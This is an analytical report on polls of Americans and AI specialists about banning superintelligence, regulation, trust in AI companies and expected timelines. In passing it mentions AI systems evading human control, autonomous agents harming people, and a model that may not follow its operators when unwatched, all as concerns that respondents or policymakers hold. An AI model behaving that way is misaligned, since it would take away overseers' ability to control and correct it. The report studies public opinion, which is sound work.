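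The fall from 64% to 58% doesn't show that opposition weakened. The 2025 figure included people who would accept superhuman AI once it was shown to be safe, and some of them may not have opposed it outright in 2026. The 2026 survey also covered voters instead of all adults. It took place in the month of Trump's online vote on renaming AI, so some respondents may have connected the term with existing products.

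### Mandatory standards, a ban or no rules at all

The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels on 10 and 11 June 2026, with a stated margin of error of 4.2 points. In the survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, and 8% disagreed. Democrats and Republicans were one point apart. The full wording of the question is in the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026).

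The statement mentioned no drawbacks and no competing view. Agreement was 86% for a similar statement on a guaranteed off switch and 84% for one on Congress addressing the risk of losing control. When the institute asked about single proposals and gave an argument from each side, support for various kinds of safety testing and review was lower, between 59% and 71%. The proposals differed, so the format can't explain the whole gap, but agreement was higher when the question included no opposing argument.

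The institute also asked people to choose between three policies, two at a time. The first was no regulation, with users responsible for anything illegal. The second was mandatory standards, including safeguards against bioweapons and against AI evading human control. The third was a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's until research proves such systems safe.

| Choice | Winner | Loser | Not sure |
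|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | Standards, 78% | No regulation, 8% | 14% |
| Standards or a temporary ban | Standards, 66% | Ban, 21% | 13% |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | Ban, 63% | No regulation, 17% | 19% |

A campaigner could use this table to report that 63% of voters want a ban, and an opponent could use it to report that 21% do. Both figures are accurate, and they are compatible because a ban can be many people's second choice. Here is one way to rank the policies that reproduces all three results, leaving out people who weren't sure:

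| Voters out of 100 | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | Standards | Ban | No regulation |
| 24 | Ban | Standards | No regulation |
| 12 | Standards | No regulation | Ban |
| 9 | No regulation | Standards | Ban |

When the choice is between a ban and no regulation, the 55 voters whose first choice is standards vote for the ban, as do the 24 whose first choice is a ban. The ban wins by 79 to 21, the same proportions as 63% to 17%. When standards are also offered, those 55 vote for standards and the ban gets only 24 votes, although nobody's preferences have changed. The real rankings may differ. Offering all three policies at once would have been the simplest way to find out, but the institute never did so.

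The 82% result is also compatible with these choices. Voters who want companies to demonstrate control could reasonably think mandatory standards would achieve this, since the description promised safeguards against AI evading human control. The ban was also much broader than the statement they had agreed with, which set a condition on AI smarter than humans. It would stop a company from building even a slightly better chatbot. The Statement on Superintelligence would allow that, so the 21% is a poor estimate of support for the Statement.

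The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) concludes that support for the ban reflects a rejection of the unregulated option more than a desire for prohibition. This conclusion is fair, and restrained for an organisation that wants AI regulated. However, the report says its questions presented regulation along with the counterargument, but the option for mandatory standards listed no drawbacks. Voters might have chosen differently if they had read that standards could delay new medicines or raise prices.

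Voters were also less keen on international cooperation, which a worldwide ban would need most. After reading arguments for and against, 55% supported working with other countries on shared safety standards and 26% opposed it. Among Republicans, 49% supported it and 33% opposed it. If Ball is right that a ban on superintelligence requires global enforcement, the idea of a ban may be much more popular than the cooperation needed to enforce it.

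### A worked example: banning local data centres

The same survey included three questions about data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. Given a choice between allowing them locally with no AI-specific rules and banning new ones, 57% of voters chose the ban and 21% chose to allow them. When the alternative to a ban was data centres with "AI guardrails", such as safety requirements and help for displaced workers, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the regulated data centres.

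A voter might most like a data centre with strict rules, settle for no data centre, and least like one without rules. She would choose a ban when the alternative is a data centre without rules and reject it when the alternative is one with strict rules, though her opinion of data centres hasn't changed. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19% of voters did this. For the ban on more powerful AI, changing the alternative reduced support from 63% to 21%.

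Pollsters can also leave out the alternative. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026) reports that 61% of 1,320 adult citizens somewhat or strongly opposed a data centre near their home in June and July, up 12 points in four months. Polls from about the same time therefore put opposition at 61%, 57% and 38%, and which figure is most useful depends on the decision being made. A town council can usually refuse planning permission but can't set safety rules for AI models, so 57% or 61% is a better guide to how its voters would react. Congress can set such rules, so the 38% is more useful to it.

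The AI Policy Institute overstated this result in its publicity. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) claims "majority support" for data centres with guardrails, but support was 47%. It also claims that 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans would accept one. Those figures come from a question whose only other option was a data centre without rules. When voters could also reject both, 44% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose the regulated data centre.

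### The polls of 2023

Between May and July 2023, the Sentience Institute, a research group, asked 1,099 American adults about banning such advanced AI. This was two years before the Future of Life Institute ran what it believed was the first large public survey specifically about such AI. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that 62.9% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans and 64.4% supported one on data centres large enough to train it.

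A YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute found almost the same figure that September. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reports that 63% thought regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, 16% disagreed and 21% didn't know.

Other questions that year concerned the six-month pause proposed in the March 2023 letter. Rethink Priorities (2023) surveyed 2,444 Americans in April and estimated that 51% of adults supported a pause, 25% opposed it and 20% were neutral. YouGov had found between 58% and 61% in favour, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities thought its more neutral wording might explain the lower figure. It told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, whereas one of YouGov's versions gave the number as more than 1,000. Rethink Priorities also described the opposing view.

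Anthis and colleagues tested the effect of arguments more directly. They found 69.1% support for the pause after respondents read the case for it, and 65.9% when they presented the question from the critics' side. The difference could be due to chance, since each figure has a margin of error of about three points. The arguments given in a question about a pause seem to affect support much less than the alternative offered in a question about a ban.

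### Do these questions create the opinions they report?

Both main sponsors have an interest in the results. The Future of Life Institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation ten days before its February 2026 poll. The AI Policy Institute and its sister organisation, the AI Policy Network, press for AI legislation, as the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) shows. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute had YouGov repeat some of its questions with the same wording, and the results were close. That is reassuring about its panel of respondents but not about the wording, because any bias there would affect both polls.

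Critics of such polls argue that most people have never thought about superintelligence and make up an answer when asked. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) makes a version of this argument against a survey by Blue Rose Research (2026), in which 69% expected superintelligent AI to be mostly harmful. ITIF calls this "a science-fiction hypothetical" and prefers another result from the survey, that 44% were optimistic about AI's future and 41% pessimistic. Rethink Priorities, which is much more sympathetic to concerns about AI, also warned that its own questions might have produced "pseudo-opinions".

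ITIF's label is partly unfair, because companies have announced that they intend to build superintelligence, and pollsters often ask about things that don't exist yet, such as a planned airport. The two results are also compatible. If everyone answered both questions, at least 13% were optimistic about AI in general but expected superintelligence to do harm. However, the polls give some support to the broader worry about invented opinions.

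The best evidence for acquiescence comes from a survey by Anthis and colleagues, in which 48.9% of respondents thought AI development was too fast, while 71.0% agreed with the statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development". At least 22% therefore supported slowing AI down without saying that development was too fast. Some may have wanted to slow it as a precaution, but acquiescence is a likely explanation for many of these answers. Majorities also supported all five bans the survey proposed, including 72.3% for a ban on robot-human hybrids, on which few people can have had a settled view.

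Voters were hesitant about the Statement when they saw it in a list. In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) put it almost word for word to 1,004 likely voters. 69% agreed and 9% disagreed, but only 45% agreed strongly and 24% weren't sure. For the principle that humanity must remain in control of AI, 67% agreed strongly and 14% weren't sure. The respondents had just read six pairs of opposing statements about AI, most of which contrasted human control or accountability with faster innovation, and this may have encouraged them to agree.

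| Fieldwork | Poll | What people supported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2023 | Anthis and colleagues | Banning AI smarter than humans | 63% |
| September 2023 | AI Policy Institute | Regulation to prevent superintelligence | 63% |
| Sept–Oct 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Never building superhuman AI, or only once safe | 64% |
| February 2026 | Future of Life Institute | Prohibition until consensus and public support | 69% |
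| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | Not building it until companies show control | 82% |
| September 2026 | Bryson Gillette | Opposition to companies building it | 58% |

Four of the six results lie between 58% and 64%, over three years and with different questions. They should vary more if respondents were inventing their answers. The highest figure is for the mildest demand, as expected if people were paying attention to the content. But a shared tendency to agree could also produce steady results, so consistency alone doesn't show whether respondents were inventing their answers.

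The choices between policies are stronger evidence, because there is no statement to agree with. Voters preferred a temporary ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but most of them abandoned it when they could have standards instead. People who were just endorsing whatever sounded cautious would have had less reason to reject the stricter policy. Polls by organisations that don't campaign on AI found similar views. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about eight in ten Americans wanted AI kept under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). CBS News found in September that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. The preference for caution therefore seems genuine, but support for any particular ban is much less settled.

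The preference has not led to much action. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk have not kept the public mobilised for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't picture themselves in the scenarios described. When voters had to choose, more chose economic disruption than AI escaping human control as their bigger worry, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI*. In a 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, 4% of Americans chose AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% who chose nuclear war.

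Pollsters at the magazine The Argument think opinion can change quickly once a theoretical danger becomes real, and one of them worries that this will take a crisis. They found that voters oppose banning automation in most industries. The exceptions are software engineering and manufacturing, the two where workers have already seen the most of AI.

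## Whether the public thinks government and companies are ready

Polls about banning superintelligence don't distinguish people who think nobody could control it from people who think nobody is preparing to. Several American polls from 2026 come closer, but none of those described here included a direct question about whether anyone has planned adequately for advanced AI. The closest questions are whether the government has done enough to regulate AI and whether it is able to. Questions about trust in company leaders, the pace of development or the president's performance are only indirect evidence, because people may have other reasons for their answers.

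### Whether the government has done enough

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65% of adult US citizens think the government has done too little to regulate AI, 26% think it has done about the right amount and 8% think it has done too much. The center, part of the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March 2026, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points.

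Pessimism about AI explains only part of the result. In the same survey, 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, so at least 23% thought the government had done too little but did not expect a negative effect. Even among the few who expected a very positive effect, 43% said "too little", though 53% were satisfied.

Majorities of Democrats (77%) and Republicans (53%) chose "too little". The figure for independents is less certain. It is 72% in the press release but 61% in the centre's later tables, probably because the tables also count people who named no party. The independents numbered only 162, so the margin of error for their figure is about ten points.

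When the Annenberg Public Policy Center repeated the question in June and July, the share saying "too little" was 68%, according to its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Before rounding, the rise was 2.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.1 to +7.2. The interval includes zero, so the rise may be due to chance.

Most respondents took part in both surveys. Comparing their answers gives a more precise test, because none of the change can come from surveying different people. Among these 1,241 people, the share answering "too little" rose by 3.4 points, with a narrower interval from −0.3 to +7.1 that just includes zero. Opinion may have moved slightly towards "too little", and there is no sign that it moved the other way.

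In March, Quinnipiac University found that 74% thought the government was not doing enough. The two pollsters used different wording and samples, and both found a clear majority. But neither question mentioned advanced AI. A respondent annoyed by scam calls and one afraid of superintelligence could both say the government had done too little, while wanting it to do quite different things.

### Whether the government could do the job

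In January, Fox News interviewed 1,005 registered voters chosen at random from a national voter file. It reports that 63% lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, while 36% had some or a great deal of confidence. The share with confidence was 39% in its 2023 poll, so it changed little over three years of hearings, executive orders and new models.

Answers to this question about readiness also depend on who is in power. The main groups with a confident majority were supporters of Trump's MAGA movement (57%), Republican men (55%) and people who called themselves very conservative (52%). Some of them were probably expressing confidence in the president, and might lose that confidence under a Democrat.

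Four months later, 77% of registered voters told Fox News that it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a sample of 1,002 and a margin of error of three points. This is only indirect evidence that voters think the government is unprepared, because a person could find regulation urgent and still believe that officials have a good plan. The January result suggests that few people believe this.

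Voters were also divided on who should be in charge. In the May poll, 54% said the technology industry should have a great deal of responsibility, 51% said the same of the federal government and 39% of state governments. When the Annenberg researchers made people choose between levels of government, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15% chose the states and 33% weren't sure. That much uncertainty about a choice between two options suggests that many people want regulation but haven't thought about who would do it.

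### Whether people trust the companies

On 30 September 2026, Quinnipiac University published a national poll of adults that followed a series of warnings about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In the poll, 45% said they had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% said "not so much", 21% had some trust, and 3% had a lot.

That 74% shows strong distrust of the executives, which isn't quite the same as a belief that their companies are unprepared. Respondents may distrust the executives because of their wealth, their politics or their plans to automate jobs, and still believe that their engineers test models carefully. Someone could also think an executive is sincere but the company's safety plan is hopeless.

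Some of the 54% in the Fox News poll may have meant that the industry should be held accountable for harm it causes, not that it should be trusted to oversee itself. People hold a factory owner responsible for a polluted river, for example, without trusting the owner to inspect the water. This could explain why voters want the industry to have so much responsibility when so few adults trust its leaders.

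Americans are more likely to want AI systems tested by independent experts than by the government or AI companies. In a 2025 Gallup survey run with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, 48% wanted the government to do so, and 37% wanted each company to do so (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Only 16% thought each company should be allowed to write its own rules. Navigator Research later found the same preference for independent experts over AI companies.

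Trust is unlikely to have improved since. In its 2026 survey with Bentley University, Gallup found that attitudes to AI had become less positive after improving for two years. The change was especially large among young adults, who had become more sceptical about how businesses use AI, among other things.

### What people would give up for safety

In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. Since 74% had little or no trust in company leaders, at least 60% of adults held both views. A larger share, 91%, called it very or somewhat important for the country to establish guardrails, but that figure is less informative because the question mentioned no downside.

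Other pollsters have put a similar choice in different words.

| Date | Source | Cautious answer | Opposing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Vigers and Lall | Keep rules on safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly: 80% | Develop AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules: 9% |
| May 2026 | Balara | Put protecting the public first: 80% | Put innovation first: 19% |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University | Require independent safety standards, even if development slows: 86% | Oppose this: 9% |

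Mentioning a rival did little to weaken support for caution in a Fox News poll from December 2025. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

Support was much lower in an August 2026 survey reported in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, where 59% wanted AI strictly regulated because of its risks and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. The word "strictly" probably explains the difference, since Gallup's respondents only had to favour keeping rules, without saying which ones. Many people seem to want safety to come first without wanting the strictest rules available, which fits the AI Policy Institute's finding that voters prefer mandatory standards to a ban.

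In the Gallup survey, 79% also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Since 80% wanted to keep safety rules even if that slowed development, at least 59% wanted both. Polls that ask about only one of these wishes can make the public look reckless or timid. The survey does not show how far behind China people would accept falling for a given gain in safety.

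### Whether AI is developing too fast

The most common question of all is about speed, and the results have been steady through 2026.

| Fieldwork | Source | Sample | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Fox News | 1,005 registered voters | 6 in 10 | 3 in 10 | 6% |
| February | Pew Research Center | 5,119 adults | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| September | AP-NORC | 2,140 adults | 64% | 27% | 8% |

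The September figures come from a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, of a probability sample interviewed between 24 and 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives the margin of error as 2.9 points. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports that 16% of respondents were not sure, whereas almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion. The share choosing "too fast" was nearly identical in both polls, so an explicit "not sure" option may attract mainly people who would otherwise say that the pace is about right.

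Two other polls found a higher and a lower share. In a poll by The Economist and YouGov, 71% answered "too quickly", according to TechRadar, while about half did in a September poll of registered voters. All of these questions measure views on readiness only indirectly, because people worried about their jobs can give the same answer as people who doubt that laws can keep up.

Quinnipiac's version was more useful because it was about what companies should do. Given four options on pace, 30% of respondents said companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% said companies should slow down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or gave no opinion.

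CBS News had reported less than two weeks earlier that Americans wanted AI development slowed but not stopped. Slowing down is the most popular course in both polls, but three in ten people in the Quinnipiac poll would go further, a large minority that the CBS headline could easily lead readers to overlook. The option they chose was to stop until evaluation is possible, so they don't necessarily want a permanent ban. They are saying that nobody can yet check these systems properly, which is closer to a judgment on readiness than any other answer on pace.

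The AP-NORC interviews ended the day before technology executives signed their voluntary accord with the White House, so the answers can't include any reaction to it. They show that confidence in politicians on AI was already low. Fortune reports that 31% of adults approved of Trump's performance on AI and 67% disapproved. Asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans, while 39% said neither could be trusted to do a good job, a response that party loyalty can't easily explain.

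### Ready for what?

Quinnipiac also asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. It found that 73% were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned, and 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

Much of this concern may be about people misusing AI rather than machines escaping control. When respondents to the same poll were asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Another 2% volunteered that neither would happen, and 12% gave no opinion. Even if all of the 33% were concerned about human survival, at least 40% of adults were concerned about it but did not choose agents as their greater worry. The survival question named no cause, so a respondent could have been thinking of a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus.

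People who worry more about misuse may also worry about AI agents. CBS News found that most Americans fear AI models acting on their own to harm people.

The two dangers call for different preparations. A government might guard against misuse by restricting who can use the most capable models, watching for suspicious orders of laboratory materials and preparing hospitals for an outbreak. To guard against autonomous agents, it would need to test whether a model follows its operators' instructions when nobody is watching, and have some way to shut it down if it doesn't. Independent testing before release could help with both, which may be one reason it is so popular. But if people think mainly of misuse, they could be satisfied with precautions that leave the problem of control unsolved.

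People can also be concerned about something they think is unlikely. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, according to Jain in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The gap between this figure and the 73% who were concerned is unsurprising. A homeowner can be concerned enough about fire to buy insurance and smoke alarms, and still think it very unlikely that the house will burn down.

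### Whether other countries have the same doubts

Doubt about readiness extends beyond the United States, although Americans seem to trust their own government less than people in most countries do. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. A median of 55% said they did. Trust was highest in India, at 89%, and lowest in Greece, at 22%. Americans were almost evenly split, with 44% trusting their country and 47% not.

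An international study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG addressed adequate planning more directly than any of the American polls. It surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries around the end of 2024. About 70% thought AI regulation was necessary, and 43% thought existing laws and safeguards were adequate. The respondents were thinking of the AI they knew, so the share who consider the laws adequate for superintelligence could well be lower.

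Doubts about companies also appear outside the United States. Most Canadians in Leger's poll doubted that companies could enforce a ban on children using social media and chatbots. Enforcing such a ban would be much easier than controlling an AI system more capable than its makers, though respondents may have been thinking of how easily teenagers can lie about their age.

These international surveys are older than most of the American ones, and answers about trust in government depend heavily on what people think of their government in general. Greece's 22%, for example, may have little to do with AI. The surveys are therefore a poor way to compare countries' AI policies, though they are good evidence that the doubts are widespread.

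### How much the issue weighs in elections

Large majorities want action, but few voters treat AI as a priority. In the poll Jain describes, only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely but did not name AI as a top issue. About 2% thought extinction was likely and did name it, so roughly two-thirds of the voters who prioritized AI did so for other reasons.

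A September poll of 1,502 registered voters had similar results. Gold (2026) reports in *The public wants a say in AI development* that AI came last on a list of 13 issues voters said they cared about, even though half of them thought it was moving too fast. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a Democrat who had run for Congress in New York as an advocate of AI regulation. Since the group would have preferred AI to rank high, the low ranking is more believable than a high one would have been.

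Lists of issues probably understate AI's influence, however, because some of its effects fall under other issues. In the Annenberg survey, 41% of employed people were very or somewhat worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. A voter with that worry might well choose "the economy" or "jobs". Another might choose "the cost of living" because of a data centre's effect on electricity bills. Data centres featured in major races as the midterms approached.

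AI can change the result of an election only if voters care about it and think one candidate would handle it better. In September, neither party had a clear advantage on the issue. The Annenberg researchers found something similar when they asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost the 2024 election, would have done a better or worse job than Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 24% said "about the same", the largest share for any of the eight. Opinion still divided sharply by party, with 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans saying Harris would have done better. But that 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy.

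None of these polls recorded how people voted in the November 2026 midterms, so they can't show whether AI affected the results. Bores's defeat can't show this either. The AI industry campaigned against him, but a candidate can lose a race for many reasons. A proper test would need to ask voters for their reasons after they had voted and compare the results with similar races in which AI played no part.

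The polls do give an idea of how large an effect could have been. Suppose 100,000 people vote in a congressional district and 6% of them, or 6,000, decide entirely on AI. If they would otherwise have split evenly, but 60% choose the candidate who promises stricter rules, that candidate gains a lead of 1,200 votes, or 1.2 percentage points. That would decide only a very close race. The 6% is also a generous estimate, because naming AI among one's top two issues is very different from voting on it alone.

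## What AI specialists say about readiness

People who research, build or professionally assess AI are far more optimistic about the technology than the public, but nearly as doubtful that governments and companies will handle it well. In autumn 2026 several of them publicly criticised the leading companies' approach to safety. In the same months the companies offered to allow more outside inspection, and OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how capable AI may become.

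### The same questions for specialists and the public

The fullest comparison of public and expert opinion comes from the Pew Research Center, which surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and put many of the same questions to 1,013 AI experts between August and October. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

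| Answer | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| More worried about too little regulation than too much | 56% | about 60% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

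The gaps in the last three rows, which are about readiness, are small. Experts and the public were 39 points apart on whether AI would be good for the country, but only four points apart on the question about the companies. If every expert answered both questions, at least 32% expected to benefit personally from AI and also worried more about too little regulation than too much.

Pew also interviewed 30 of the experts at length. One, at a university, said that members of Congress "don't understand it at all" but that regulation was very important. Although the public was gloomier than the experts on some other questions, only 33% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of truck drivers within 20 years, compared with 62% of experts, presumably because more of the experts expected self-driving trucks to work.

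In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). They asked about AI that could experience the world from its own point of view, including feelings such as pleasure and pain. No such system is known to exist. The median researcher put the chance of one by 2034 at 25%, and the median member of the public put it at 30%. Because these forecasts are similar, they probably don't explain the two groups' disagreements about policy.

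| Statement | Researchers who agreed | Public who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should implement safeguards now | 68% | 85% |
| Governments should regulate such systems now | 41% | 66% |
| Developers should never choose to build such systems | 17% | 41% |
| Such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI | 46% | 59% |

The researchers were evenly split on immediate regulation, with 40% against. But 78% rejected the idea that governments should never regulate such systems, slightly more than the 70% of the public who did. At least 18% of researchers therefore seem to have opposed immediate regulation without ruling it out forever. Each person rated seven of 14 statements, chosen at random, so about 290 researchers answered each one and the margin of error is nearly six points. The 25-point gap on regulation is much too large to be due to chance. The figures for safeguards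 are less informative, because the statement named no particular risk.

### How the choice of specialists changes the result

There is no complete list of AI specialists from which to draw a random sample, so Pew's researchers compiled their own from authors and presenters at 21 conferences in 2023 and 2024. The conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research. The list would have missed engineers who train models at companies but never publish or give talks. Pew also could not weight the answers, because there are no reliable figures for the whole profession. Its percentages therefore describe only the people who replied.

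McClain and colleagues found that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. In a sample split equally between the two groups, the figure would be 49.5%, so whether "most experts" distrust the companies depends on how many academics are in the sample. Responses also differed by sex, with 63% of the men and 36% of the women expecting AI to be good for the country. The overall figure of 56% implies that roughly three-quarters of the respondents were men.

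Dreksler and colleagues surveyed a narrower group, researchers who had published in leading AI venues. These researchers are likely to understand how the systems work but less likely to know how a regulator works, and judging readiness requires both kinds of knowledge.

### How soon specialists expect more capable AI

Whether a plan for AI is adequate depends on what is coming and when, and Anthropic's staff and the American public have very different expectations. Anthropic put mostly the same questions to its staff and to American adults in August 2026. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

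The two samples are hard to compare. In *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the research, Park (2026) explains that the 10,980 adults came from an opt-in panel and the 1,334 staff came from every department, so some of these "specialists" must work in sales or law. Between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left those people out. If 20% answered "don't know" on Nobel-level discoveries, the 39% would be about 31% of all adults. The staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option.

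The staff may hold these expectations because they see more of what AI can do. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. It may also be that people who expect fast progress apply for jobs at Anthropic. The survey can't separate these explanations, but it does help locate the disagreement, because the staff and the public held similar views of what AI could already do. In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

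A broader panel expects slower change. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports forecasts from AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. Between 20 April and 11 May, the institute asked when AI would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful tasks and at no more than five times the cost. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming that this would happen, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

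News reports could easily shorten this to "experts expect AGI by 2050", which drops the 20% chance that it won't arrive this century. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a rough overall forecast:

- by 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%
- by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

On these figures, the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. But a 20% chance within 13 years is high enough to plan for, since governments prepare for floods and epidemics that are much less likely.

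The panel may also underestimate how fast AI is improving. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the longest software tasks that a model can complete at least 80% of the time, measuring length by how long a skilled person needs. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened and before it closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. The rise from 1.5 hours was most of the increase that the experts had expected over eight months.

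The panellists have raised their forecasts of AI's importance. Among experts who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

The institute's results also show how much the gap between experts and the public depends on who is in the public group. The institute found that 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years, almost the same as Pew's 56%. But 42% of its public group agreed, compared with 17% in Pew's survey. A change in public opinion could explain part of this difference, though Gallup found American attitudes becoming less positive in 2026. More likely, the institute's public group was more positive because it consists largely of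 especially engaged people who had taken part in earlier research.

Some company insiders expect much faster progress. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI model fully training its own successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI able to design its own successor "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". A law that takes five years to pass and enforce might be far too late on Clark's forecast, even if it would be early enough on the median panellist's.

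### Extinction and the priority of safety research

The best-known survey of AI researchers on extinction dates from autumn 2023, when AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording of the question, saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

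Researchers gave inconsistent answers when questions were worded differently. AI Impacts asked one group how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and the median answer was 5%. It asked another group about the same outcome if caused specifically by people's inability to control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. The second event is only one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Wording also affected the timelines. Researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but put the automation of every occupation at 2116. These answers are evidence that many researchers took the danger seriously, but they are poor estimates of how large it is.

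About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, and those with strong views on the subject may have been more likely to reply. The question closest to readiness was a simpler one, whether safety research deserved more priority than it was getting, and 70% thought it did. They answered in 2023, before companies had built most of their current testing and monitoring, so the result doesn't show whether researchers would consider today's effort sufficient.

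### How outside reviewers grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute asks a few specialists to grade AI companies' work rather than give their general impressions. The latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) was released in July. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the method. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies, mostly using public policies, research, news reports and the companies' own disclosures. The institute also sent each company a questionnaire. Five completed it, and Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond.

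The index has 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety covers a company's preparations for the most extreme dangers, such as losing control of its own AI.

No company scored above a C+ overall. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reports scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, and Fs for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. On the American scale, an A is worth 4, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F 0. An average can hide a serious weakness. If all six areas count equally, five Bs and a D in existential safety average (5 × 3 + 1) / 6, or 2.67. This is almost exactly Anthropic's score, though its actual grades may have been distributed differently.

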